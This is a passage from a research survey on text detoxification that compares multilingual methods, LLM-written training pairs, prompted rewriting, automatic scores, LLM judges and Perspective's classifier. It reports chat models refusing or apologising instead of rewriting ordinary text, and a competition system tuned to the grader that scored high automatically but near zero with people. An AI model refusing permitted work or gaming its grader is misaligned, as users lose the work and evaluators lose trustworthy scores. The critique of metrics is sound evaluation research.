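|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.090 | 0.319 | 0.275 | 0.315 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| German | 0.287 | 0.362 | 0.233 | 0.392 | 0.396 | 0.733 |
| Chinese | 0.069 | 0.175 | 0.027 | 0.083 | 0.109 | 0.201 |
| Arabic | 0.294 | 0.456 | 0.206 | 0.365 | 0.270 | 0.695 |
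| Hindi | 0.035 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.142 | 0.194 | 0.298 |
| Ukrainian | 0.032 | 0.328 | 0.201 | 0.343 | 0.460 | 0.790 |
| Russian | 0.048 | 0.255 | 0.223 | 0.359 | 0.383 | 0.732 |
| Amharic | 0.217 | 0.270 | 0.075 | 0.178 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

In all eight languages, translating a comment into English, detoxifying it and translating it back did worse than deleting listed words. In German, Chinese, Arabic and Amharic it did worse than leaving the comment unchanged. Each of the two translations can lose details or alter the wording, and this J penalises any departure from the human version. Translating the training pairs instead worked better in every language, probably because the user's sentence is never translated, so translation errors affect only the training examples.

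mBART's average score across languages, including English, was almost the same whether it was trained on the 400 human-written pairs per language (0.282) or on translated pairs (0.291). The human-written pairs worked better in German, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic, perhaps because insults differ between cultures. For example, comparing people to animals is a common insult in Hindi and Amharic, while some toxic German text consists of wordplay about refugees.

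### Languages without any pairs

The 2025 competition tested this problem by covering 15 languages but supplying training pairs for only the nine from 2024. The other six were Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, report that their system ranked first both on the languages with pairs and on those without. They translated all 3,600 available pairs into each of the six languages that had none and used the results to train Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. The prompt lists the offensive words in the sentence and includes three similar sentences with their rewrites. It then gives the model four steps: identify the toxic parts, work out the content, rewrite it in neutral words, and check the result.

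The system's J was 0.802 in French, which had no pairs, and 0.446 in Amharic, which had 400. Dang and D'Elia found that the strongest predictor of a language's score was how much text and technology already existed for it. A large multilingual model's French is evidently good enough to work without pairs, but 400 pairs can't make up for its weak Amharic.

These scores may overstate how well the system would work in practice. It generates three rewrites of each sentence and, according to Dang and D'Elia, picks the one with the highest J, calculated using the human reference rewrite, which a moderator's software would not have.

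### Pairs written by language models

Large language models can also write the polite halves. For SynthDetoxM, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) had nine open models rewrite toxic sentences in German, French, Spanish and Russian, with ten examples in the prompt. They discarded refusals and rewrites that barely lowered the toxicity score. For each sentence they kept the candidate with the highest product of style accuracy and similarity, which gave 16,000 pairs. They then trained mT0 on different sets and compared J:

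| Language | 400 human pairs | 400 synthetic pairs | 4,000 synthetic pairs | Best prompted open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.446 | 0.460 | 0.482 | 0.402 |
| Spanish | 0.344 | 0.402 | 0.470 | 0.443 |
| Russian | 0.472 | 0.475 | 0.546 | 0.428 |

Another table in the same work gives somewhat different values for these trained models, but in the same order. With equal numbers of pairs, synthetic pairs had a clear advantage only in Spanish. Most of the gain came from having ten times as many pairs.

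The comparison is partly circular, because the same measures were used to select the synthetic pairs and to grade the trained models. When GPT-4o compared outputs without those measures, it rated the model trained on all the synthetic pairs better in 59% of cases and the one trained on human pairs better in 19%. Moskovskiy and colleagues suspect that the human-written examples are too complex or subtle for a fairly small model to learn from well.

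In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave all three crowdsourcing tasks to one model, GPT-4o-mini. They first used it to rewrite ParaDetox, then trained BART separately on the old and new versions. Training on the synthetic pairs produced more fluent output (0.91 against 0.71) that kept less of the meaning (0.70 against 0.85). Yuan and colleagues call the two versions comparable, but human-written pairs had helped most with preserving meaning.

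They then applied the method to 11,905 posts that earlier researchers had labelled as hate speech. GPT-4o-mini refused to rewrite 4,103 of them, and a longer prompt recovered only 474 of those. The resulting dataset, ParaDeHate, has 8,276 pairs, one for every post the model rewrote, so the later checks for meaning and toxicity seem to have rejected nothing. A model that checks its own rewrites may be inclined to approve them.

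In *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) used ChatGPT to write pairs for their system, DetoxLLM. They trained it on text from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter and tested it on text from those sites and others, including Facebook, YouTube and Fox News. Human raters gave one of the top two grades to 67.5% of its rewrites, compared with 40.6% for the original ParaDetox model.

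Model size could explain much of that lead, because DetoxLLM is built on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which is far larger than BART. When Khondaker and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on the human-written ParaDetox pairs instead, its J on the new sites was 0.60, higher than DetoxLLM's 0.55. DetoxLLM removed more toxicity, but the ParaDetox-trained model stayed much closer to the original meaning.

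### Asking a model to rewrite the sentence

A capable language model may need no training on pairs. Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024), in *GPT-DETOX*, gave GPT-3.5 the ParaDetox test sentences with a one-line instruction to replace only the offensive words. GPT-3.5 had a J of 0.70, slightly above the 0.68 of the trained BART model. Adding ten pairs from the training set to the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the sentence, raised J to 0.77. Three annotators preferred the output of this version to BART's in 76% of comparisons for removing toxicity, 81% for keeping the meaning and 84% for fluency.

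On a second dataset, in which sociolinguists had rewritten offensive Reddit comments, GPT-3.5 with ten examples only matched a T5 model trained on the pairs, with a J of 0.70. Pesaranghader and colleagues also report a J of 0.89 on ParaDetox, but they generated many rewrites with different prompts and kept whichever had the highest J, so that figure mainly measures how well one can search for a high score.

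Without examples, GPT-3.5 did not follow the instruction to leave the other words alone and wrote long, formal paraphrases. One commenter threatened to come to somebody's house and cut them if they changed his edits again. The rewrite began "Please refrain from modifying any of my edits" and mentioned "a negative consequence", replacing the threat of violence with a formal request and a vague warning. Examples kept the rewrites closer to the original but left more toxicity behind. One version changed "cut you" to "confront you" and received a J of 0.95, although the writer was still threatening to come to the person's house.

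The model also reversed the meaning of some messages. It twice changed "i wish i could spit my unvaccinated saliva on you and your family" to "I wish you and your family well".

Refusals are another problem, and automatic scores can miss them. Khondaker and colleagues found that small chat models from 2023 often apologized instead of rewriting the text. An apology is polite and fluent, so the chat version of LLaMA-2 reached a style accuracy of 98%, but its average similarity to the input was only 0.20. Yuan and colleagues tested 20 ParaDetox sentences, of which GPT-4o rewrote 70% and GPT-4o-mini 80%. GPT-4o-mini refused 34% of the time on hate speech, which suggests that refusals become more common as the content gets worse.

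More recent models have been tested on Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026), in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, compared four of them with their own system, Tatoxa, on the 600 Tatar sentences from the 2025 competition and 701 new ones. The table gives J.

| System | Competition sentences | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
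| Human rewrites | 0.825 | 0.854 |
| Tatoxa | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.539 | 0.642 |

Tatoxa is an mT0 model trained on Russian pairs that Alimova and colleagues translated into Tatar. They first improved the translation system, then discarded pairs whose translations were not close enough to the Russian. For each sentence, Tatoxa generates 180 candidates and selects one by combining a toxicity score with a similarity score. The evaluation uses the same kind of toxicity classifier and the same similarity measure, which gives Tatoxa an advantage over models that generate a single output.

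Deletion beat Claude and GPT-5 on the competition sentences, but this doesn't mean people would prefer it. GPT-5 made 90% of those sentences non-toxic, compared with 78% for deletion. GPT-5 scored lower on similarity, at 0.73 against 0.90, because it reworded more. The human annotators were told to change as little as possible, and the fluency score measures closeness to their versions, so a free rewrite gets a lower J even if it is good. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released stronger models since, which may handle Tatar better.

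### What is left for masking

In English, filling masked gaps is now hard to justify as a complete method. A model trained on a few thousand pairs keeps the meaning far more often, and a prompted model needs only a handful of examples. CondBERT does even worse in other languages. Its average J over the nine languages of the 2024 competition was 0.213, while deleting listed words scored 0.302.

Word lists have stayed in use more than gap-filling has. Deleting listed words outscored GPT-4 in Chinese, Arabic and Amharic, and it also works as a last step after a model's rewrite. In Alimova and colleagues' tests, a multilingual mT0 model scored at most 0.580 on the competition sentences by itself and 0.616 when the researchers deleted any listed words it had left in. Dang and D'Elia used such a list to mark offensive words in their prompt.

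Masking is still reasonable when a small model has to run on cheap hardware, or when a language has no paired examples and large models handle it badly. It also suits an editor who wants to approve each replaced word. The rest of the text stays as it was, so the edits are easier to check, though not more accurate.

### What the pairs count as toxic

A model trained on paired examples learns what counts as toxic from the people or models that wrote them. The ParaDetox workers had to remove whatever sounded offensive, and the final check covered insults and swear words. The multilingual pairs, like the competition, are limited to open rudeness, and Dementieva and colleagues also excluded deep insults and hatred towards people or groups. Such pairs give a model many examples of removing obscenities but few of handling contemptuous claims made in ordinary words.

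ParaDetox also leaves out sentences whose whole point is hostile. Workers gave up on rewriting "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise" and "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives", because removing the offence would have changed the meaning. This makes the remaining pairs more faithful, but the training data then contains no examples of sentences the model should leave alone, and the model will still rewrite such sentences when given them.

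For DetoxLLM, Khondaker and colleagues instead kept these hostile sentences in the training data, paired with harmless rewrites that don't preserve the meaning. They also added a second model that compares the input and output and warns the user if the meaning has changed, though the warning doesn't restore the original meaning. The second model classified 83% of test pairs correctly.

ParaDeHate has no such warning, and its rewrites of hostile messages often change what the messages say. One post added a string of racist and sexist insults to Donald Trump's claim that the politician Maxine Waters had a low IQ. The rewrite repeats the claim about her IQ and adds that Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors". Another post used a homophobic slur for people who keep certain secrets on Twitter, and GPT-4o-mini changed the slur to "not being open", an accusation the writer never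 made. The classifier that graded these rewrites also rated 31% of the original hate-speech posts as non-toxic.

Some prejudice remains in the rewrites even where the rules exclude it. One of the ten German examples that Moskovskiy and colleagues gave their models was a comment calling Asians "freaks" and "not human". The human rewrite calls them "unbelievable, almost superhuman", which replaces the insult with praise but still sets Asians apart from other people. Perspective's score fell from 0.57 to 0.24, while a second classifier's score rose from 0.27 to 0.995. In another example, the rewrite changed "young invaders" to "young immigrants" but kept the complaint about hiring psychologists for them.

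The result was similar when GPT-3.5 rewrote one Reddit comment using four prompts. The commenter had refused a group "the respect of being called women" and then insulted them obscenely. All four rewrites removed the obscenity and kept the refusal. Three called the group "deluded" and got a J of 0. The fourth said "i don't acknowledge their identity as women with respect", called their views "misguided and troubled", and got 0.74.

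## How rewrites are scored

Most comparisons of detoxification systems use automatic scores, because paying people to read thousands of rewrites is slow and expensive. Dale and colleagues checked their scores against human ratings of the same rewrites using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the rewrites in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The last column shows how well the raters agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha).

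| Aim | Score used in J | Correlation with people | Alternative score | Correlation with people | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style accuracy | Toxicity classifier's yes/no label | 0.51 | Classifier's confidence | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Content similarity | Similarity of embeddings | 0.34 | BLEU | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Fluency | Grammar classifier | 0.54 | Perplexity | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Correlation and alpha are different scales, so these figures don't mean that the classifier agrees with people better than people agree with each other. But when raters disagree, their average is noisy, so no automatic score can match it closely. Of the aims, content similarity has both the lowest correlation and the lowest alpha.

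### Style accuracy

Any text the toxicity classifier accepts counts toward style accuracy, even if it is unrelated to the input. The measure can also undervalue good rewrites. Dale and colleagues found this when they tested their systems on changing the sentiment of Yelp reviews, for which earlier researchers had collected human rewrites. A sentiment classifier accepted 81% of the human rewrites, 93% of ParaGeDi's and 95% of those from the retrieval system, which returns another review. Since the human rewrites were presumably almost all correct, Dale and colleagues treat any style accuracy above 0.81 on this test as unreliable.

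*A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 entries in a Russian detoxification competition, including human rewrites and unchanged copies of the input. The classifier rated 85% of the human rewrites non-toxic, but up to 98% of a system's outputs. Crowdworkers judged the human rewrites non-toxic more often than any system's outputs.

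The classifier's scores for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.42 with the crowdworkers' judgments. The correlation was highest for two systems that delete or replace known toxic words, and much lower for human rewrites, which are subtler. Logacheva and colleagues conclude that automatic scores may fail to distinguish between good systems, which is what researchers most need them to do.

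A classifier can also be too strict. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found that human ratings of text generated by language models differed substantially from Perspective's scores after detoxification. The gap appeared among the texts that Perspective still scored as highly toxic, many of which were false alarms.

### Fluency

Dale and colleagues used a grammar classifier trained on English sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Its scores matched human judgments better than perplexity did. Perplexity gives better scores to common phrases than to unusual but correct ones.

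Russian had no such labelled collection, so Logacheva and colleagues created bad sentences by randomly replacing, deleting or shuffling words. The scores from a classifier trained on these sentences had a correlation of only 0.015 with people's ratings of individual sentences. Detoxification systems probably make different mistakes from these random edits. The raters also excused errors that were already in the original, which a classifier can't do if it sees only the rewrite.

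The 2024 multilingual competition measured fluency with chrF, which scores how much a rewrite's letter sequences overlap with those of a human version. chrF penalises rewrites that are worded differently from the human version, and it can give a high score to a slightly garbled copy of that version.

### When the insult is part of the meaning

When an insult carries part of a sentence's meaning, removing it changes that meaning. Dale and colleagues' definition of detoxification allows for this by setting only a minimum for similarity to the original. But J multiplies by the full similarity score, so it still rewards closeness to the toxic original above that minimum.

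One of the texts in Park's experiment was "You're a liar and a fraud. Everyone knows you're fake." The narrow edit was "You're not being entirely honest, and some might have concerns about your authenticity." The free rewrite suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and 23 of the 31 judges preferred the narrow edit. A system that instead wrote "You're a saint and a friend. Everyone knows you're kind." would reverse the accusation.

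The simplest part of BLEU is the share of a rewrite's words that also occur in the original. Seven of the ten words in the flattering rewrite do, but only two of the 13 in the narrow edit ("you're" and "and"). If both rewrites get full marks for style and fluency, their J scores are

Flattering rewrite: 1 × 7/10 × 1 = 0.70
Narrow edit: 1 × 2/13 × 1 ≈ 0.15

and the wrong one wins easily.

Embeddings depend less on exact words, but they have the same problem. Suppose a sentence's embedding is (1, 1), where the first number represents a complaint and the second represents an insult. Embedding similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Removing the insult gives (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. Removing the complaint instead gives (0, 1), which has the same cosine, so the score doesn't distinguish the right removal from the wrong one. Replacing the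 insult with its antonym can score higher than either removal, even though it reverses the meaning, because antonyms often have similar embeddings. If the replacement gave (1, 0.5), the cosine would be 0.95.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a test around this weakness. They wrote two rewrites of each source sentence. One changed the style a lot but kept the content, while the other stayed close to the original wording but contained an error, such as a swapped or missing fact. Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content. For the 50 detoxification rewrites, whose source sentences came from ParaDetox, the scores had these correlations with the ratings:

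| Score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.45 |
| Cosine of embeddings | −0.13 (not significant) |
| BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word | −0.07 (not significant) |
| BLEURT, a similarity measure learned from data | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B, asked to rate content preservation | 0.72 |

BLEU tended to give higher scores to the rewrites that people considered worse. The test was designed to make similarity in wording conflict with similarity in content, so it shows that these scores can fail badly, but not how often they do. On outputs from real style-transfer systems for other tasks, such as formality and simplification, the average correlation with human judgments was 0.57 for BLEU and 0.69 for BERTScore, which was slightly higher than the 0.64 for Llama. Pauli and colleagues suggest that the successful outputs of those systems happened to resemble their inputs, which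 makes similarity look like a better measure than it is.

The standard test sets also leave out the sentences where the problem is worst, because they include only sentences that annotators found could be detoxified. When Dementieva and colleagues collected their multilingual pairs, annotators found that only 1,103 of 3,521 toxic German sentences and 1,181 of 2,100 toxic Arabic sentences could be detoxified.

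### Attempts to repair the similarity score

One proposal, first made for sentiment transfer, is to mask the style words before comparing a sentence with its rewrite. This removes the penalty for changing an insult, but it can hide a reversal of meaning. If the list of style words contained both "dumb" and "thoughtful", then "a dumb comment" and "a thoughtful comment" would be identical after masking.

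Pauli and colleagues argue that a content score should take the intended change of style into account. They give a language model the original sentence and three different instructions: rewrite it in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For each token of the rewrite, they take the highest of the three probabilities that the model assigns:

C = (1/n) Σ log max(p(style), p(paraphrase), p(repeat)),

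where the sum runs over the n tokens. A polite substitute can be likely under the first instruction even if it would be a poor paraphrase. An invented fact should be unlikely under all three, so it lowers the score. With a model of 8 billion parameters, this score had a correlation of 0.49 with people on the detoxification test. That is far better than the cosine of embeddings, but only slightly better than BLEURT and well below the much larger Llama model that simply gave a rating.

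Comparing the rewrite with a human version might also help, since the human writer has decided which parts of the meaning to keep. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) tested a weighted average of two cosine similarities, 40% to the toxic input and 60% to the human rewrite. In five of nine languages, similarity to the input alone agreed better with human judgments. A sentence can have many good rewrites, and a system shouldn't lose marks for choosing a different one from the human writer.

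Human raters can follow more precise rules about which changes are acceptable. Logacheva and colleagues told their raters to accept vague substitutes, such as "person" for "idiot", but to reject any other partial loss of meaning. For *AraDetox* (2026), a collection of Arabic rewrites, three native speakers answered separate questions about whether each rewrite removed the offence, kept the meaning and introduced new content. Their agreement was high, with Fleiss' kappa between 0.715 and 0.795, where 1 is perfect. Their answers about new content helped to show that GPT's longer rewrites mostly added material without changing the main meaning.

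Khondaker and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve meaning when a sentence can't be detoxified. Their raters graded these outputs only on whether they were toxic, so a system didn't lose marks for changing the meaning of a message that consisted entirely of abuse.

### The nine-language benchmark

Protasov and colleagues ran the broadest test of these scores, using the outputs of 20 systems from the 2024 competition. The inputs were 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages, and native speakers rated about 16,600 pairs of inputs and outputs. They judged whether the output was fluent, whether it meant the same as the input, and which of the two was more toxic.

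chrF scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency in English, German, Ukrainian, Arabic and Chinese. XCOMET, a model designed to grade translations, did better. It compares the toxic text, the rewrite and a rewrite written by a person. XCOMET's agreement with human ratings was moderate in Amharic and Russian but weak in German and Hindi. A compressed version, XCOMET-lite, performed about as well as the largest one.

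For toxicity, Protasov and colleagues replaced the classifier's score for the output with a relative one. An output gets 0 if the classifier scores it as more toxic than the input, and 1 if it scores as at least as neutral as the human rewrite. The relative score matched human judgments better than the old score in every language except English.

The old version of the combined score J, which used the classifier's score, similarity to the input and chrF, agreed least with people in all nine languages. Researchers used it to compare deletion, translation through English and GPT-4 across languages, so small differences in those results mean little. A new version with the relative toxicity score, XCOMET-lite and the weighted similarity agreed most with people in five languages, and a version without a separate similarity score agreed most in the other four.

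### Language models as judges

The benchmark also tested language models as judges by prompting them with instructions and a few examples. No model was best at everything. For fluency, XCOMET-lite clearly beat the language models only in Amharic and Chinese, and Llama 3.3 70B did best in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian. For toxicity, the relative classifier score beat all the language models only in Chinese, while GPT-4.1-mini did well in every language.

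The models did worse at judging content. In six languages, the weighted similarity score agreed with people's judgments better than any of the models did. This seems to contradict Llama's strong result in Pauli and colleagues' test, but the results probably differ because the rewrites did. Competition systems often change only a few words, so similarity works fairly well on their outputs, whereas Pauli and colleagues deliberately included rewrites that were close in wording but wrong.

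Protasov and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the human ratings. It gave the best results for toxicity in five languages and was at or near the top for content in most languages. They trained it on the outputs of 14 systems and tested it on the outputs of the other six. All the systems had rewritten the same toxic sentences, so the training data already included the test sentences, with other rewrites and their ratings. The model might do worse on new sentences.

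Results can also change with the data. In the benchmark's Russian data, the relative toxicity score did much worse than nearly all the language models. On the 2022 Russian competition data, a similar score did better than both language models that Protasov and colleagues tested.

Which system ranks first can depend on the scoring method. After the 2025 competition, the organisers rescored the entries with a language model trained on human preferences. Dang and D'Elia's system, which had led the automatic ranking, fell to third place both on the languages with training pairs and on those without.

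Park found that a judge can agree with people overall while disagreeing about individual texts. Human judges preferred the free rewrite for 65% of the 60 texts, while GPT-4o preferred it for 70% and GPT-4o-mini for 77%. Where both the people and the model had a clear preference, GPT-4o agreed with the people on 67% of texts and GPT-4o-mini on 69%. But people preferred the free rewrite for 39 of the 54 texts on which they had a clear preference, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with them 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for GPT-4o-mini. On the harsher texts, people preferred the narrow edit about as often as the free rewrite, but neither model showed this pattern. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better judges.

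### What one number hides

J combines the scores for the three aims, so very different systems can get the same result. A rewrite that scores 0.8 on each aim has a J of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. A system that produced only such rewrites would score about the same as one whose rewrites were perfect half the time and useless the other half. ParaGeDi could therefore get a J of 55 out of 100 from human raters even though only 20% of its rewrites got full marks. Logacheva and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by making every human rating 0 or 1, so their human J is the share of rewrites that are acceptable on all three aims.

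J also does not show which aim a system failed. A polite rewrite that loses half the content might score 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A rewrite that keeps the content but that the classifier rates as equally likely to be toxic or non-toxic might also score 0.5 (0.5 × 1 × 1). A children's website would probably prefer the first rewrite, while someone editing a witness statement would probably prefer the second.

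Changing the weights in a combined score can reverse the ranking of two rewrites. Park compared narrow edits and free rewrites of 30 texts using a weighted sum of similarity and the fall in Perspective's score. With all the weight on similarity, the narrow edit scored higher for 26 texts. With 40% of the weight on toxicity, it scored higher for 13, and with all the weight on toxicity, it scored higher for seven.

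Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023) notes that researchers choose different automatic measures, sometimes arbitrarily. Two papers can both report J but compute it with different classifiers and similarity models.

### Systems that optimise for the grader

A system can raise its score by learning to produce text that scores well on the automatic measures. One team in the Russian competition generated artificial sentences, selected those with the highest automatic scores and added them to its training data. The table compares this "adversarial" system with other entries, some of them based on ruT5, a Russian encoder-decoder.

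| Entry | Automatic J | Human J |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial system | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| ruT5-large, best of 20 candidates | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| ruT5-clean | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| ruT5, organisers' baseline | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Human rewrites | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Unchanged copies | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The adversarial system had the highest automatic J, but people rated it last, below the unchanged copies. They rated human rewrites highest, although these ranked eleventh on automatic J. The ruT5-large team generated 20 candidates for each sentence and kept the one with the highest J, which broke no obvious rule of good practice. Its automatic score was far above that of the baseline, which used a smaller model and didn't select candidates this way, yet people rated the two almost equally.

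Across all 15 entries, the rank correlation between automatic and human J was 0.35. Leaving out the adversarial system and the human rewrites raises it to 0.82, according to a calculation from the scores Logacheva and colleagues published. Much of this agreement comes from the four entries that both rankings place last, and the correlation among the other nine is only 0.47. J can therefore identify a poor system that wasn't optimised for it, but it is much less useful for choosing between good ones.

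Using separate classifiers to choose and grade the rewrites gives only partial protection. Dale and colleagues trained theirs on different comments, but with labels from the same source. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 10% of toxic rewrites, and a system writes ten toxic candidates for a sentence. If the errors are independent across candidates, the classifier has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of accepting at least one. If the system submits an accepted candidate, a grader that makes the same mistakes will accept it too, so about 65% of such sentences will count as successes. A grader with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes would catch 90% of the toxic rewrites the system submits. Two classifiers trained on the same kind of labels probably fall somewhere in between, and they are most likely to share the errors that come from the labels.

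## What a toxicity classifier measures and where it errs

Many toxicity classifiers share errors because they were trained on the same labels, which Jigsaw collected and published. Jigsaw also built Perspective, a classifier whose failures are unusually well documented. Tracing how Perspective processes a comment shows where the errors can arise.

### What Perspective reads

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study of chatbots that talk to people who post toxic comments, lists some comments that moderators had removed, with their Perspective scores. One comment, which scored 0.83, begins "How stupid are these politicians!!" and then says that only merit should earn people an opportunity.

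Perspective computed that score from the text alone, without taking into account the article under discussion, the earlier comments or who was speaking to whom. In their 2026 review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues point out that the same text therefore got the same score in every setting. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from Jigsaw's published documentation.

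Whether a message is harmful sometimes depends on its context. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". An adult stranger might send this to a 13-year-old, or an older sibling might send it while planning a surprise present. A classifier that reads only the message has to give both the same score.

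Early versions of Perspective converted each word into an embedding. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It learns how much weight to give blocks of one to four bytes at each position. It therefore needs no fixed vocabulary, which should help it recognise insults disguised with misspellings or symbols.

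Lees and colleagues first trained this model to restore damaged text, half of it from a general multilingual collection and half from a store of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then trained it on 38 million labelled records, heavily skewed towards English, derived from comments that websites had sent to Perspective.

### How people labelled the comments

In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) reconstructed how Jigsaw collected its original labels. Crowdworkers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. At least ten people rated each comment, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label.

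Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave a discussion. The crowdworkers' instructions were looser, describing a comment that was rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues note in the 2026 review that either condition was enough under these instructions.

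A crowdworker following the instructions could label the comment about stupid politicians toxic because it is rude. The public definition also requires that a comment be likely to make someone leave the discussion, and in a heated political discussion this one might not be.

The looser rule also covers polite comments that drive people away, such as a calm remark that some group doesn't belong in the country, so the labels could in principle include implied hatred. But the raters saw each comment in isolation, and they may have missed insinuations about groups they didn't belong to.

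The wording also varied between datasets. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) explain that a "toxic" rating in Civil Comments meant the comment was rude or unreasonable enough to make a reader somewhat likely to leave. This definition again joins the two conditions. Each comment's label is the fraction of raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic".

It is also uncertain how often toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. The same comment can repel one reader and hold another's attention, so a rater asked to predict whether "a user" would leave must first imagine a particular kind of user.

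Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, although who rates a text can affect its label. Sabadin and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators who held more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English.

A separate set of Perspective models were trained on professional moderators' decisions instead. The New York Times shared 16 million comments, going back to 2007, with its moderators' decisions and reasons. These models score qualities such as "incoherent", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject". Rieder and Skop report that other news outlets use the "likely to reject" score, so the Times's standards have influenced moderation elsewhere.

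### What the score means

Jigsaw describes the score as the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic. It doesn't measure severity. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, "Honestly fuck you for that" scored 0.93, higher than the politicians comment. This means that Perspective estimated a higher probability that a reader would find it toxic, but not that it was slightly more harmful.

Even as a probability, the score is hard to interpret. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, while real discussions usually contain far fewer. Suppose that a score s is an accurate probability on the balanced set and that a share r of the comments on a website are toxic. If the toxic and non-toxic comments otherwise resemble those in the balanced set, the probability that a comment with score s is toxic is

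p = (s × r) / (s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − r)).

Reichert and colleagues count about 8% of comments in Civil Comments as toxic. At that rate, a score of 0.8 corresponds to only a 26% probability that a comment is toxic, and a score of 0.7 to 17%. Many researchers nevertheless use 0.7 as the threshold for toxicity, often without reporting or justifying the choice.

The scores also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a list of changes or letting users keep an older version. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that researchers give to language models to see whether the continuations are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.

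The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity part of HELM, a widely used set of tests. A researcher who compared a new detoxification method with older published scores could have mistaken an update to Perspective for an improvement in the method.

### Testing for two opposite errors

A toxicity classifier can flag harmless text or miss harmful text. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems for both errors in October 2026, using HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences, and its versions in ten other languages. The harmless sentences resemble hate speech. Some mention a minority, some quote a hateful remark to condemn it, and others contain a harmless swear word or a slur that its targets have reclaimed. The hateful sentences belittle a group without slurs, profanity or open insults.

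The systems included a word list, a toxicity classifier published by TextDetox, and three guard models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe requests to chatbots. The table gives the English results.

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implied hate missed | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| TextDetox classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
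| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

For the four trained models, the last column gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and guessing would give 0.5. The word list has no scores to rank, so its figure is the average of its accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones. Individual human annotators reached 0.99 on that average.

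The TextDetox classifier could barely distinguish implied hate from similar but harmless sentences. Changing its threshold would either catch more hate and flag more harmless sentences, or do the reverse. PolyGuard's scores separated the two much better, but its threshold was so low that it flagged most of the harmless sentences.

A threshold that works in one language may not work in another. The TextDetox classifier typically scored harmless sentences 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of implied hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, but flagged more harmless sentences in Portuguese. A rewriting system graded by this classifier could look more successful in French only because scores are lower there.

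In some languages, larger guard models helped little. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 63% of implied hate in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. Sabadin and colleagues tested the guard models outside their intended task, and two of the three authors work for a company that builds moderation systems. But others can check the results, because every system tested, including the word list, is openly available.

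### Naming an identity

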